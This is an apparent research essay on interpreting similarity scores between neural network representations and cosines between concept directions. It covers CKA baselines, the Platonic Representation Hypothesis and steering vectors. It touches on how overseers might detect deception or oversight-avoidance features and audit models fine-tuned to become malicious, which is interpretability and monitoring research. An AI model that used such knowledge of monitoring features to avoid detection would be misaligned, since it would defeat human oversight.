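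Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarities that researchers often find between separately trained models. The models may have converged on efficient ways of solving the same problems, or they may share mainly the easiest features, which dominate every comparison. Both could be true. The difference matters to an overseer because whether a model is deceiving its user is probably not an easy feature. It depends on what the model has said, what is true and what the user believes, and lies may also be uncommon in the training data. If large models follow the same pattern as small ones, such a feature would have little effect on the distances between activations, and a comparison of two models could easily miss it.

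## Comparisons across trained models: the choice of score and baseline

Many researchers take similarities between separately trained models as a sign that the models have learned the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Its argument is that a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog both come from the same event in the world, so a network that models enough photographs, or enough sentences, has to capture the events behind them.

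If this is right, agreement between models is good evidence about concepts. Structure that many unrelated models share would be more likely to reflect the world than a quirk of one training run, and an overseer who understood a concept in one model could expect to find it in other models.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The match was closest for CLIP models, which learn from pictures and text together, but vision models trained without captions showed the same trend.

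They also cite experiments that join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi used a learned linear map plus a shift to join image networks trained on different datasets, and the combined network still worked well. Others have since found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model is enough for good image captions.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why trained models might develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on different senses might never agree completely,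 because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### What three scores measure

To test whether models agree, one has to choose a way of scoring agreement. The most popular score in machine learning is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the activations of two models for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. Then

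CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products, with each table treated as one long vector. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components:

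CKA = [sum over i and j of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²] / [√(sum of λᵢ²) √(sum of μⱼ²)]

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance of X along its i-th component, and uᵢ is a unit vector that records where each input falls along that component. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. Each match between components counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so a shared direction with ten times the variance of another in both X and Y counts a hundred times as much.

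Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations until they lie as close as possible to the other's, and measures the distance that remains. Researchers usually centre both sets and scale them to the same total size first. Directions with more variance still count for more, but only in proportion to the variance itself. Suppose two models each have one direction with a variance of 10 and ten directions with a variance of 1. The table shows the scores if they agree perfectly on some of these directions and are unrelated on the rest. (Procrustes similarity here is 1 minus half the squared distance.)

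| What the models share | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large direction | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Only the ten small directions | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Two models could share ten of eleven features and have a CKA of 0.09. In Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one, so it would count about a hundred times as much in CKA if each feature had a single direction.

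Huh and colleagues mainly used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. If four of ten neighbours match, the score for that input is 0.4. The score ignores how far away the neighbours are and how distant groups of inputs are positioned relative to each other. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) instead divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different inputs across both lists, so the same example scores 4/16, or 0.25. Raw values from different scores are therefore not comparable.

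### Why researchers disagreed about CKA

Kornblith and colleagues had a good reason to give high-variance directions more weight. Earlier scores based on canonical correlation ignored variance, so any invertible linear map left them unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property can't distinguish between representations once the number of dimensions reaches the number of inputs. They also tested whether each score could be used to match corresponding layers across ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Linear CKA gave the correct match 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with at most 15.1 per cent for the canonical correlation scores.

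In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed what this weighting can hide. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. For each score, they found the share they had to delete before the layer differed more from the original than the last layers of two BERT models trained from different random starts differed from each other. CKA reached that threshold at 97 per cent, when a probe's accuracy at judging sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85 per cent, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent. A variant of canonical correlation reached it at 55 per cent, but it also rated the same layer of two differently initialised models as further apart than quite different layers of one model.

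Davari and colleagues found in 2022 that moving a subset of activations could change CKA almost at will. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), this was possible without changing how the network behaved. For example, suppose 1,000 activations vary equally in 50 independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each, so that two of them are typically about 10 apart. If we pick 20 at random and move them all by 50 along one direction, the variance in that direction rises to about 50. The CKA between the original and altered sets is then about 0.14, although 98 per cent of the activations are identical. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) recommends scores based on the order of distances because a small proportion of outliers can change them only by a limited amount.

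### Scores for unrelated models

A score also needs a null baseline, the value to expect when the two things compared are unrelated. For CKA this can be far from zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if two models' activations are independent random numbers with variance 1, the squared covariances between their dimensions add up to pq/(n−1) on average, where p and q are the numbers of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. When both models have d dimensions, this gives a CKA of roughly d/(n+d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would have a CKA of about 0.5 if each had 1,024 dimensions, and about 0.89 if each had 8,192.

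Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so their baselines are lower, but wider models can still look more alike just because they are wider. The nearest-neighbour score has a baseline of k/(n−1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Reporting the best match among many layers raises the baseline further. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other. But deeper models still have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance, and they also tend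 to be wider.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by keeping the first model's activations in order and randomly shuffling the second model's activations across inputs. This breaks any relationship between the models but leaves the geometry of each unchanged. After 200 shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated activations would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. If the observed score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is 0. For example, an observed score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25.

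When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the baseline is computed by applying each shuffle to all layers of the second model at once, repeating the whole search, and recording the new maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best score still gives an inflated result, because it is the highest of many. Debiased CKA also corrects for width, and the shuffled baseline closely matches it, but shuffling works for any score and can also account for the search over layers.

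### Which findings of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 pictures and captions. They then checked how strongly each score still rose with the language model's ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
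| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

So as models become more capable, they increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs converge. Short distances don't seem to match either, since a version of CKA that emphasises nearby points showed no alignment after calibration. Comparing language models with video models gave the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only neighbourhood relations converge. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are compatible with some global convergence, but most of the apparent trend came from width and depth.

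Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a more favourable explanation of why neighbours match across models when the global geometry doesn't. On their account, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions for a few attributes, and different models use the same attributes with different weights. Two inputs that share most of their attributes will therefore be close in every model, while the distances between less similar inputs depend on the weights. Their evidence is that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often matched better across models than the original activations did.

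They also dispute the explanation based on width, because real activations are far from random and wider models may have more similar geometries as their attribute directions interfere less with one another. This objection is fair for the random-data formula, but weaker against the shuffled baseline, which uses the real activations. If wider models were really more alike, more of the trend in CKA should remain after calibration.

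A score can beat a shuffled baseline, however, even when two models agree only coarsely. Shuffling destroys every connection between a picture and its caption, so anything the two have in common can push the score above the threshold. If both models merely separated portraits from maps, many of their nearest neighbours would match. One could test for finer agreement by shuffling captions only among the portraits, and Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles of this kind. Without such a test, a significant score establishes that two models share some structure, but not which concepts are involved.

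It is also somewhat unclear what models could be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure, but argues that their representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues describe a more concrete endpoint, in which the dot product of two events' activations reflects how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict. But fire and smoke would then be close because they occur together, even though they are different concepts.

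*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that such scores can't solve its puzzle about a badly lit horse being mistaken for a dog, because two models that made the same mistake would agree perfectly.

### Data quality and rare concepts

Huh and colleagues expect alignment to rise as models improve, but a model's training data affect both. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate samples from the same source. In their simplest case, a linear rule generates the answers, random noise is added to them, and each network has to recover the rule. If α is the number of training examples per input dimension and S is the ratio of signal to noise, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

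S / [S + 1/(α − 1)] when α is above 1

αS / [S + 1/(1 − α)] when α is below 1

| Examples per dimension | Correlation when S = 1 | Correlation when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Agreement collapses at one example per dimension because the network then has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including its noise. The formula assumes that the inputs in both samples vary along the same directions, but simulations without that assumption matched it well. Agreement between image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled pictures was also lowest near the point where the network could just fit its training data, and it fell as the proportion of wrong labels rose.

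With plenty of data, both linear networks approach the true rule and so become more similar, much as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But alignment was a poor guide to performance. Some groups of networks predicted equally well but differed in how closely their members aligned, and in other cases the better-performing group was less aligned. High alignment may therefore reflect clean data more than a more accurate representation of the world.

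Training data also covers some concepts more than others. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement fitted a noise level inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the noise. If other concepts follow the same pattern, models will agree least about those that seldom appear in training, and a high average score over ordinary text would be a poor guide to how well models agree about them.

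### Choosing the inputs

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how much the choice of score matters when the correct geometry is known. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a two-dimensional map, which ordinary signal processing can recover from a recording. They used RSA to compare this map with 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages. Trained speech and audio models typically scored 0.90 and simple spectral features 0.85. A vision model that had never processed speech scored 0.33. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, so a score at that level in this test is not evidence that a model learned the vowel map through training.

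RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Leaving out the untrained networks and the vision model lowered the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.91. The trained models also scored higher than the spectral features by a similar margin on all three measures.

The choice of vowels made a much bigger difference. Khaous and Wisniewski wanted to measure an advantage of trained models that was 0.0545, but two researchers who each picked five English vowel categories at random would get advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only 0.005. Merging the 28 categories into twelve raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so coarser categories made poor models look better.

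Picking the best layer also inflated the results, because a deep model has many layers to choose from and a spectral baseline has only one. This advantage accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin. None of the 32 comparisons that Khaous and Wisniewski checked held up when they compared the systems at matched depths.

These figures come from vowels, and the result about composition comes from English alone. The ranking of models was more stable than the size of the gaps between them. Two random sets of fourteen vowels gave rankings that correlated at 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.54 with sets of five. Someone comparing how two language models arrange kinds of harmful request also has to decide which kinds to include and whether to merge fraud with blackmail, but has no reference comparable to the vowel map for checking the result.

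### The same score for different networks

Even with well-chosen inputs, a high score does not show how each network produces its geometry. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5 per cent accurate.

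| Measurement | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units' responses are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first four rows compare each kind of network with ordinary ones, and only the fourth shows a significant difference. RSA, CKA and Procrustes can't detect a change that only rotates the activations, so it isn't surprising that they didn't detect a reorganisation of the units. This matters for a claim that two models use the same circuit, which requires similar units, but not for a claim that they have similar concept directions, because a direction can be spread over many units. The difference on blurred digits is small but statistically significant, and it wasn't apparent from the scores on clean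 digits.

Bertram and colleagues also found that, in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to bring all the scores close to their maximum. Two systems could therefore score as similar because a small part of each matches, even if the rest does something different.

Klabunde and colleagues found a larger gap between similarity in activations and agreement in predictions among image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. On ImageNet, the classifiers' activations became more alike as this resistance increased, but their predictions agreed less often. Measured by CKA and Procrustes, two classifiers' activations were slightly more similar for pictures they labelled differently than for pictures they labelled the same way. Retraining the final layer brought the predictions closer together, which suggests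 that the classifiers had applied different weights to similar activations. On two smaller image datasets, most of the scores showed no reliable rise in similarity.

A whole-system score also doesn't identify which concepts two models share. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translation, in which one model's activations can be turned into the other's, from concept consistency, in which individual concepts match one to one. They trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of models to achieve one or the other, and found that achieving one did not reliably produce the other. The experiments that join two networks with a linear map are evidence of translation. They show that the second network can use information from the first, but the two may still divide that information into different concepts.

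### What to report with a score

To interpret a similarity score, a reader needs to know which inputs the researcher used, how many there were, and how they were selected and grouped. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category, because no summary statistic they tried could replace the list. The number of inputs needed depends on the score. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images, but a version of CKA that emphasises nearby points needed more.

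The report should also name the score, including k for a nearest-neighbour score, and state whether the activations were centred and scaled to equal length. Bangachev and colleagues found that centring and scaling together consistently raised the agreement between models, so two studies that differ only in this step could reach different conclusions. The report should include the null baseline and the number of comparisons behind the reported value.

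For example, suppose a researcher compares 768 pairs of layers from two models on 1,024 listed captions, using centred activations, and reports the highest linear CKA, 0.62. If repeating the whole search on shuffled captions gave a threshold of 0.55, the calibrated score would be about 0.16. That would be evidence that the models share some structure in how they represent these captions. It would be evidence that they represent deception alike only if enough of the captions involved deception to affect the score.

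## Cosine similarity between concept directions in one model

Two directions from the same layer of one model share coordinates, so researchers can compute their cosine without rotation, matching or a search across layers. They use such cosines to argue that a model represents two concepts as related or distinct. But each direction is the difference between average activations on sets of texts that researchers chose, and that choice can affect the cosine as much as the model does.

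### Building a direction and detecting a concept with it

The standard way to compute a concept direction is the difference of means. Suppose the average activation is (4,3) for stories in which someone admits an error and (3,4) for stories in which someone hides one. The direction is (4,3) − (3,4) = (1,−1). Researchers detect the concept in a new text by projecting the text's activation onto this direction, which means taking the dot product of the two, often after scaling one or both to length 1. Without scaling, the dot product is 1 for the first average and −1 for the second, so the direction separates the two averages even though the cosine between them is 0.96.

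*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. The researchers paired each concept with a named opposite, such as admitting and hiding an error, and described the contrast in a sentence or two. Two language models then wrote matched stories, one for each side, with the same setup and characters. They wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each concept, across five languages and ten genres. The full set of about two million stories cost roughly $500. The researchers ran the stories through open models with eight or nine billion parameters, averaged the activations for each side, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story, and subtracted one side's average from the other's.

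The directions classified new stories almost perfectly. When the researchers built a direction without the stories from one language, one genre or one of the two models that wrote them, the median AUROC on the omitted stories was still at least 0.993.

The directions performed less well on real text. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by how strongly their tokens pointed along each direction. For each side of each concept, another language model judged whether the highlighted words in the top 128 texts clearly expressed it. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in every model, but only about half of the top-ranked texts passed (49 to 54 per cent, depending on the model and the source). Some texts may have failed only because people rarely write about certain concepts, such as unsafe memory access. Still, an overseer needs to decide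 whether a given conversation contains deception, which is much harder than finding one good example among 128,000 texts. The researchers also warn that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

### What changes a cosine when the concepts stay the same

Subtracting an average of (3,3) from (3,4) and (4,3) lowered their cosine from 0.96 to 0. If we subtract their own average, (3.5,3.5), instead, they become (−0.5,0.5) and (0.5,−0.5), and their cosine is −1. Any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after we centre them on their own average. If we centre n perpendicular vectors of equal length on their average, each pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three vectors.

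The choice of zero point can determine whether two emotions look similar. Suppose one coordinate measures how emotional a text is and another how pleasant it is, with neutral text at (0,0), love at (2,1) and hate at (2,−1). Love and hate have a cosine of 0.6 when measured from neutral text, because both are emotional, but −1 when measured from their average. Both values are correct, so neither alone shows how similarly the model represents the two emotions.

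In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted emotion directions from synthetic stories. According to Scherbakov and colleagues, the method measures each emotion against the average of all the others. They object that most of the others are negative, so a direction for calm would largely measure pleasantness rather than the contrast between calm and anxiety, and it would change if the list of emotions changed. The stories for different emotions were also written independently, so differences in topic and style could affect the directions. Removing components found in neutral text reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

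The objection seems right about cosines, since calm and joy may have a high cosine simply because both are pleasant. But pairing each concept with an opposite doesn't remove the problem. In Scherbakov and colleagues' own collection, the largest shared component is also a contrast between good and bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and sabotage and exploitation at the other. It accounts for 23 to 25 per cent of the directions' total squared length in each of three models. To argue that a model relates two emotions more specifically, a researcher would need to remove this component and show that what remains of the two directions is still similar.

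A constant offset distorts cosines between concept directions less than cosines between activations, because it is present in both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other. A very large coordinate can cause more distortion. Two vectors of 4,096 unrelated entries with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 have a cosine close to 0. Adding one more coordinate with the value 100 to both raises their cosine to about 10,000/(10,000 + 4,096), or 0.71. If every activation has such a coordinate, all activations look similar. The coordinate cancels in a difference of means only if its average is the same in both groups of texts.

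The participation ratio, (sum of vᵢ²)²/(sum of vᵢ⁴), can show whether a few coordinates dominate a vector. It is 1 when a single coordinate has all the length and equals the number of coordinates when all are equally large. It is about 2 for the vectors with the coordinate of 100. Scherbakov and colleagues report a median in the hundreds for their directions in the middle layers, so a few coordinates do not dominate a typical direction. The activations they project may still have offsets, and readings for different concepts have different averages and spreads. They usually standardise each concept's readings before comparing them across concepts.

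### When adding 1 ruins the score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how much an offset can distort cosine similarity. They compared ways of scoring whether a label such as "red beak" correctly describes a neuron. Their cosine score compares the neuron's activations over many inputs with a list showing which inputs contain the concept, using the same arithmetic as a cosine between two directions. Across networks whose neurons had known meanings, cosine was the second-best score on average, just behind correlation.

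They then added 1 to every activation in a network that recognises attributes of birds. This doesn't affect what the network can compute, because the next layer can subtract the constant. But cosine's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table (the text says from 0.99 to 0.01), on a scale where 1 means that every correct label outranks every wrong one. None of the other scores changed.

For example, suppose a neuron's activations for four pictures are (1,0,0,0). Only the first picture shows a red beak, and the first three show feathers.

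| Label | Cosine before | Cosine after adding 1 | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red beak (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Feathers (1,1,1,0) | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

After the change, the neuron seems to be active all the time, so the best-matching label is one that is nearly always true. Correlation doesn't change, because it is cosine after centring. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using correlation instead of cosine.

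### How large a cosine has to be

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero. Among 1,036 such directions, the highest cosine across all 536,130 pairs would be only about 0.075. By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions is overwhelming evidence that the concepts are related.

Random directions are the wrong standard, because trained models don't spread their vectors evenly. *Representational Capacity* found that the average cosine between the starting vectors of two tokens was between 0.1 and 0.9 in many open models and close to 0 in others. Concept directions crowd together too. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated that their 1,036 directions in one model, Qwen3-8B, have only 10.3 effective dimensions. For vectors of length 1, this figure is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine over all pairs, so the average squared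 cosine is about 0.097. The typical cosine between two of the concepts is therefore about 0.31 in size, twenty times the level for random directions.

The high typical cosine between concepts weakens one of the study's own checks. To confirm that the largest shared component is about good and bad, the researchers built a separate direction from Amazon reviews by subtracting the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews. This direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of the concept directions, an average that closely follows the shared component. That is far above chance for random directions, but no larger than the typical cosine between two arbitrary concepts in the collection. The check therefore adds little support for the interpretation, which may well be correct anyway, since the concepts at either end of the component do look good and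 bad.

The same cosine can also mean different things in different models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six models that turn whole sentences into vectors, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.76 in one model and 0.19 in another. Yet the models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings. Tacheny then fitted an increasing function for each model to convert its cosines into human ratings. This made the models comparable, but the converted scores no longer matched the ratings of people who had been given different instructions.

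Nobody has human ratings for most pairs of concept directions, so researchers need controls taken from the model itself. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They measured how a list of examples, such as four sports, shifts a model's activation for the last word, and tried to predict the shift from the starting vectors of the words. They first subtracted the average shift over many lists to remove effects common to all lists. For a lower baseline, they fitted the same kind of prediction to mismatched lists and shifts. For an upper limit, they reordered the words in each list and compared the new shift with the old one, which gave a cosine of at most about 0.6. Their predictions for new lists reached over 80 per cent of this limit at most layers. A cosine of 0.5, though well below 1, was therefore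 close to the best that any prediction ignoring word order could achieve.

For concept directions, the lower baseline could be the cosine similarity between directions for unrelated contrasts, using the same format and layer. The upper limit could be the similarity between two directions for the same concept, built from separate texts.

### A stable average of examples that disagree

With enough texts, the second of these controls nearly always gives a high number. When Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 matched pairs, the directions from the two halves had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. This doesn't mean that individual stories agree. If c is the typical cosine between the differences from two single pairs, and all the differences have about the same length, two separate averages over n pairs will have a cosine of about

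c / [c + (1 − c)/n]

With n = 500, a value of 0.9945 corresponds to a c of only about 0.27. Averaging hides that the individual differences point in rather different directions.

Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that disagreement among examples has practical consequences. A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. For each question, he took the activation after the answer that fit the behaviour and subtracted the activation after the answer that didn't. He then averaged the differences.

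Steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way for behaviours whose individual differences were closer in direction to their average. About a third of answers moved the wrong way overall, but the share for a single behaviour ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. Averaging partly cancelled the parts of the differences that disagreed, so a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences have equal lengths, these ratios imply a typical cosine between two single differences of about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and at most 0.06 for the least. At 0.06, two averages over 250 questions each would still have a cosine of about 0.94, so checking only that the direction is reproducible would not reveal how much the individual differences disagree.

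Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation for some behaviours. His evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviours in one fairly old model, but the conclusion is easy to test elsewhere, because anyone who has computed a difference of means already has the individual differences. Reporting how well those differences agree would be more informative than reporting how reproducible their average is.

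### Families in the map of 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues mapped related concepts by linking those of their directions that were among each other's nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B. They used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups and named fifteen of the groups. They then calculated the average cosine similarity within each group in Qwen and in two models from other companies.

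| Family | Concepts | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Admitting you don't know | 36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random groups of the same size averaged about 0.07. Many of the families make sense, and some would interest an overseer. For example, "Hiding and deflecting" includes avoiding oversight, corporate secrecy, cover-ups, hidden triggers and fake auditors. The researchers had originally filed these under different headings.

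The high cosines in Qwen are partly circular evidence, because the algorithm picked the families for being close together in Qwen. The families also stay close together in the other two models, which is stronger evidence. The random groups are a rather weak control, though. Their average cosine is low because positive and negative values cancel, whereas the algorithm selected for positive cosines and could use either side of each contrast. With typical cosines of 0.31, it would probably find tight-looking groups even if the directions shared only a few broad components, such as good against bad or order against chaos. A stricter test would keep those components, shuffle everything else and rerun the algorithm.

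The overall pattern of cosines between concepts is also similar across models. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed its cosines with the other 1,035, compared the lists across models, as in RSA, and found a median rank correlation of 0.987. They conclude that the three models are interchangeable for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours.

That seems fair for these three models and these stories. But all three models read the same stories, so some of the agreement could come from the texts. Within Qwen, directions for the same concept had a median cosine of only 0.87 when they came from different story-writing models' stories, which is evidence that the texts matter. A direct test would build Qwen's map from one writer's stories and Llama's from the other's. If the maps still matched, that would be much better evidence that the models organise these concepts alike.

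### What shared wording can explain

Matched stories share characters and a situation but differ in wording. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how well words alone could separate the two sides of each contrast. They represented each English story by its word and word-pair frequencies and used a difference of means, as they had with activations. The median AUROC was 0.986, and removing common words such as "the" and "to" barely lowered it. So the near-perfect classification of new stories from activations doesn't by itself show that the activations contain information beyond vocabulary. Truthfulness versus lying was among the hardest contrasts to separate by words, with an AUROC of 0.834.

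The researchers then tested whether the directions depended on a few distinctive words. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with nouns such as "thing" or "place" and rebuilt the direction. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were universalism, at 0.91, and a concept about utilitarian reasoning, at 0.78. When they replaced 60 other words instead, every cosine was at least 0.98.

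This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the direction for admitting an error is just a direction for "sorry". It doesn't rule out vocabulary in general, because the stories on the two sides still differ in many less distinctive words. It may not be possible to separate a concept completely from its wording, since a story can only convey the concept through words. But a story where someone apologises at length for a small mistake to hide a large one would serve the same purpose as the green but ripe apples. If the activation still points towards hiding, wording is a much less likely explanation.

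Shared wording can also make two directions similar. Suppose apologetic language contributes a fraction p of the squared length of both directions, pointing the same way in each, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the directions is then p. If a researcher's stories about guilt and about honesty both have apologies on the same side of the contrast, and p is 0.5, the two directions will have a cosine of 0.5 even if the model's representations of guilt and honesty have nothing else in common.

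An auditor can also use cosine similarity to compare directions for misbehaviour from different training runs. For example, the auditor might train one copy of a model to write insecure code and another to give harmful medical advice, then subtract the original model's average activation from each copy's. The two resulting directions might have a high cosine because both copies have become generally malicious or, if all the training examples were short and blunt, because both have learned to answer in that style. Training a third copy on harmless examples in the same style would help to distinguish these explanations. If its direction is as similar to the other two as they are to each other, their similarity isn't evidence of malice.

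### High, near-zero and negative cosines

If two directions have a high cosine, pushing an activation along one also raises its projection onto the other, in proportion to the cosine. This geometric fact has practical uses, but no fixed cosine value shows that two directions stand for the same concept. In Qwen, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference, higher than the 0.87 between two directions for the same concept derived from different writers' stories. Scherbakov and colleagues show that each concept is further from its nearest neighbour than sampling noise would explain. But their test compared random halves of the stories, and both halves contained both writers' work, so it doesn't show whether warmth and empathy would stay distinct if the writer changed.

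Two directions with a cosine of 0.943 also differ more than they might seem to. They are about 19 degrees apart, and the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is a third as long as the whole direction. Later layers might depend mainly on that perpendicular part. A similar problem arises in pruning, which removes layers to make models smaller. Researchers often estimate a layer's importance by how much it turns the activation, as measured by cosine. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can score arbitrarily low on such a measure and still be crucial. In a range of language models, they found that the measure was often only weakly or moderately correlated with the performance lost when they removed the layer.

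A near-zero cosine means that pushing activations along one direction barely changes the reading on the other, at least at that layer, but it is weak evidence that two concepts are distinct. Using too few examples can lower the cosine even when the concept is the same. Directions built from only eight stories per side had cosines of just 0.39 to 0.47 with other directions for the same concept. The type of prompt also matters. Joschka Braun built directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found cosines between types ranging from 0.86 down to 0.07. Yet the directions steered about equally well on average, and for many pairs of prompt types, they succeeded and failed on much the same behaviours. One reason for the low cosines is that some prompts already included the answer and others stopped just before it, so the model was performing different computations when its activations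 were measured.

Perpendicular directions can have the same effect on an output. If the output depends on the sum of two coordinates, adding (1,0) raises it as much as adding (0,1). Readings along perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together if the two properties tend to occur in the same texts. For example, if the lies in a dataset are usually long, a lie detector and a length detector may both give high readings on the same texts even though their directions have a cosine of 0. Testing both detectors on short lies and long honest answers would show whether their readings still rise and fall together.

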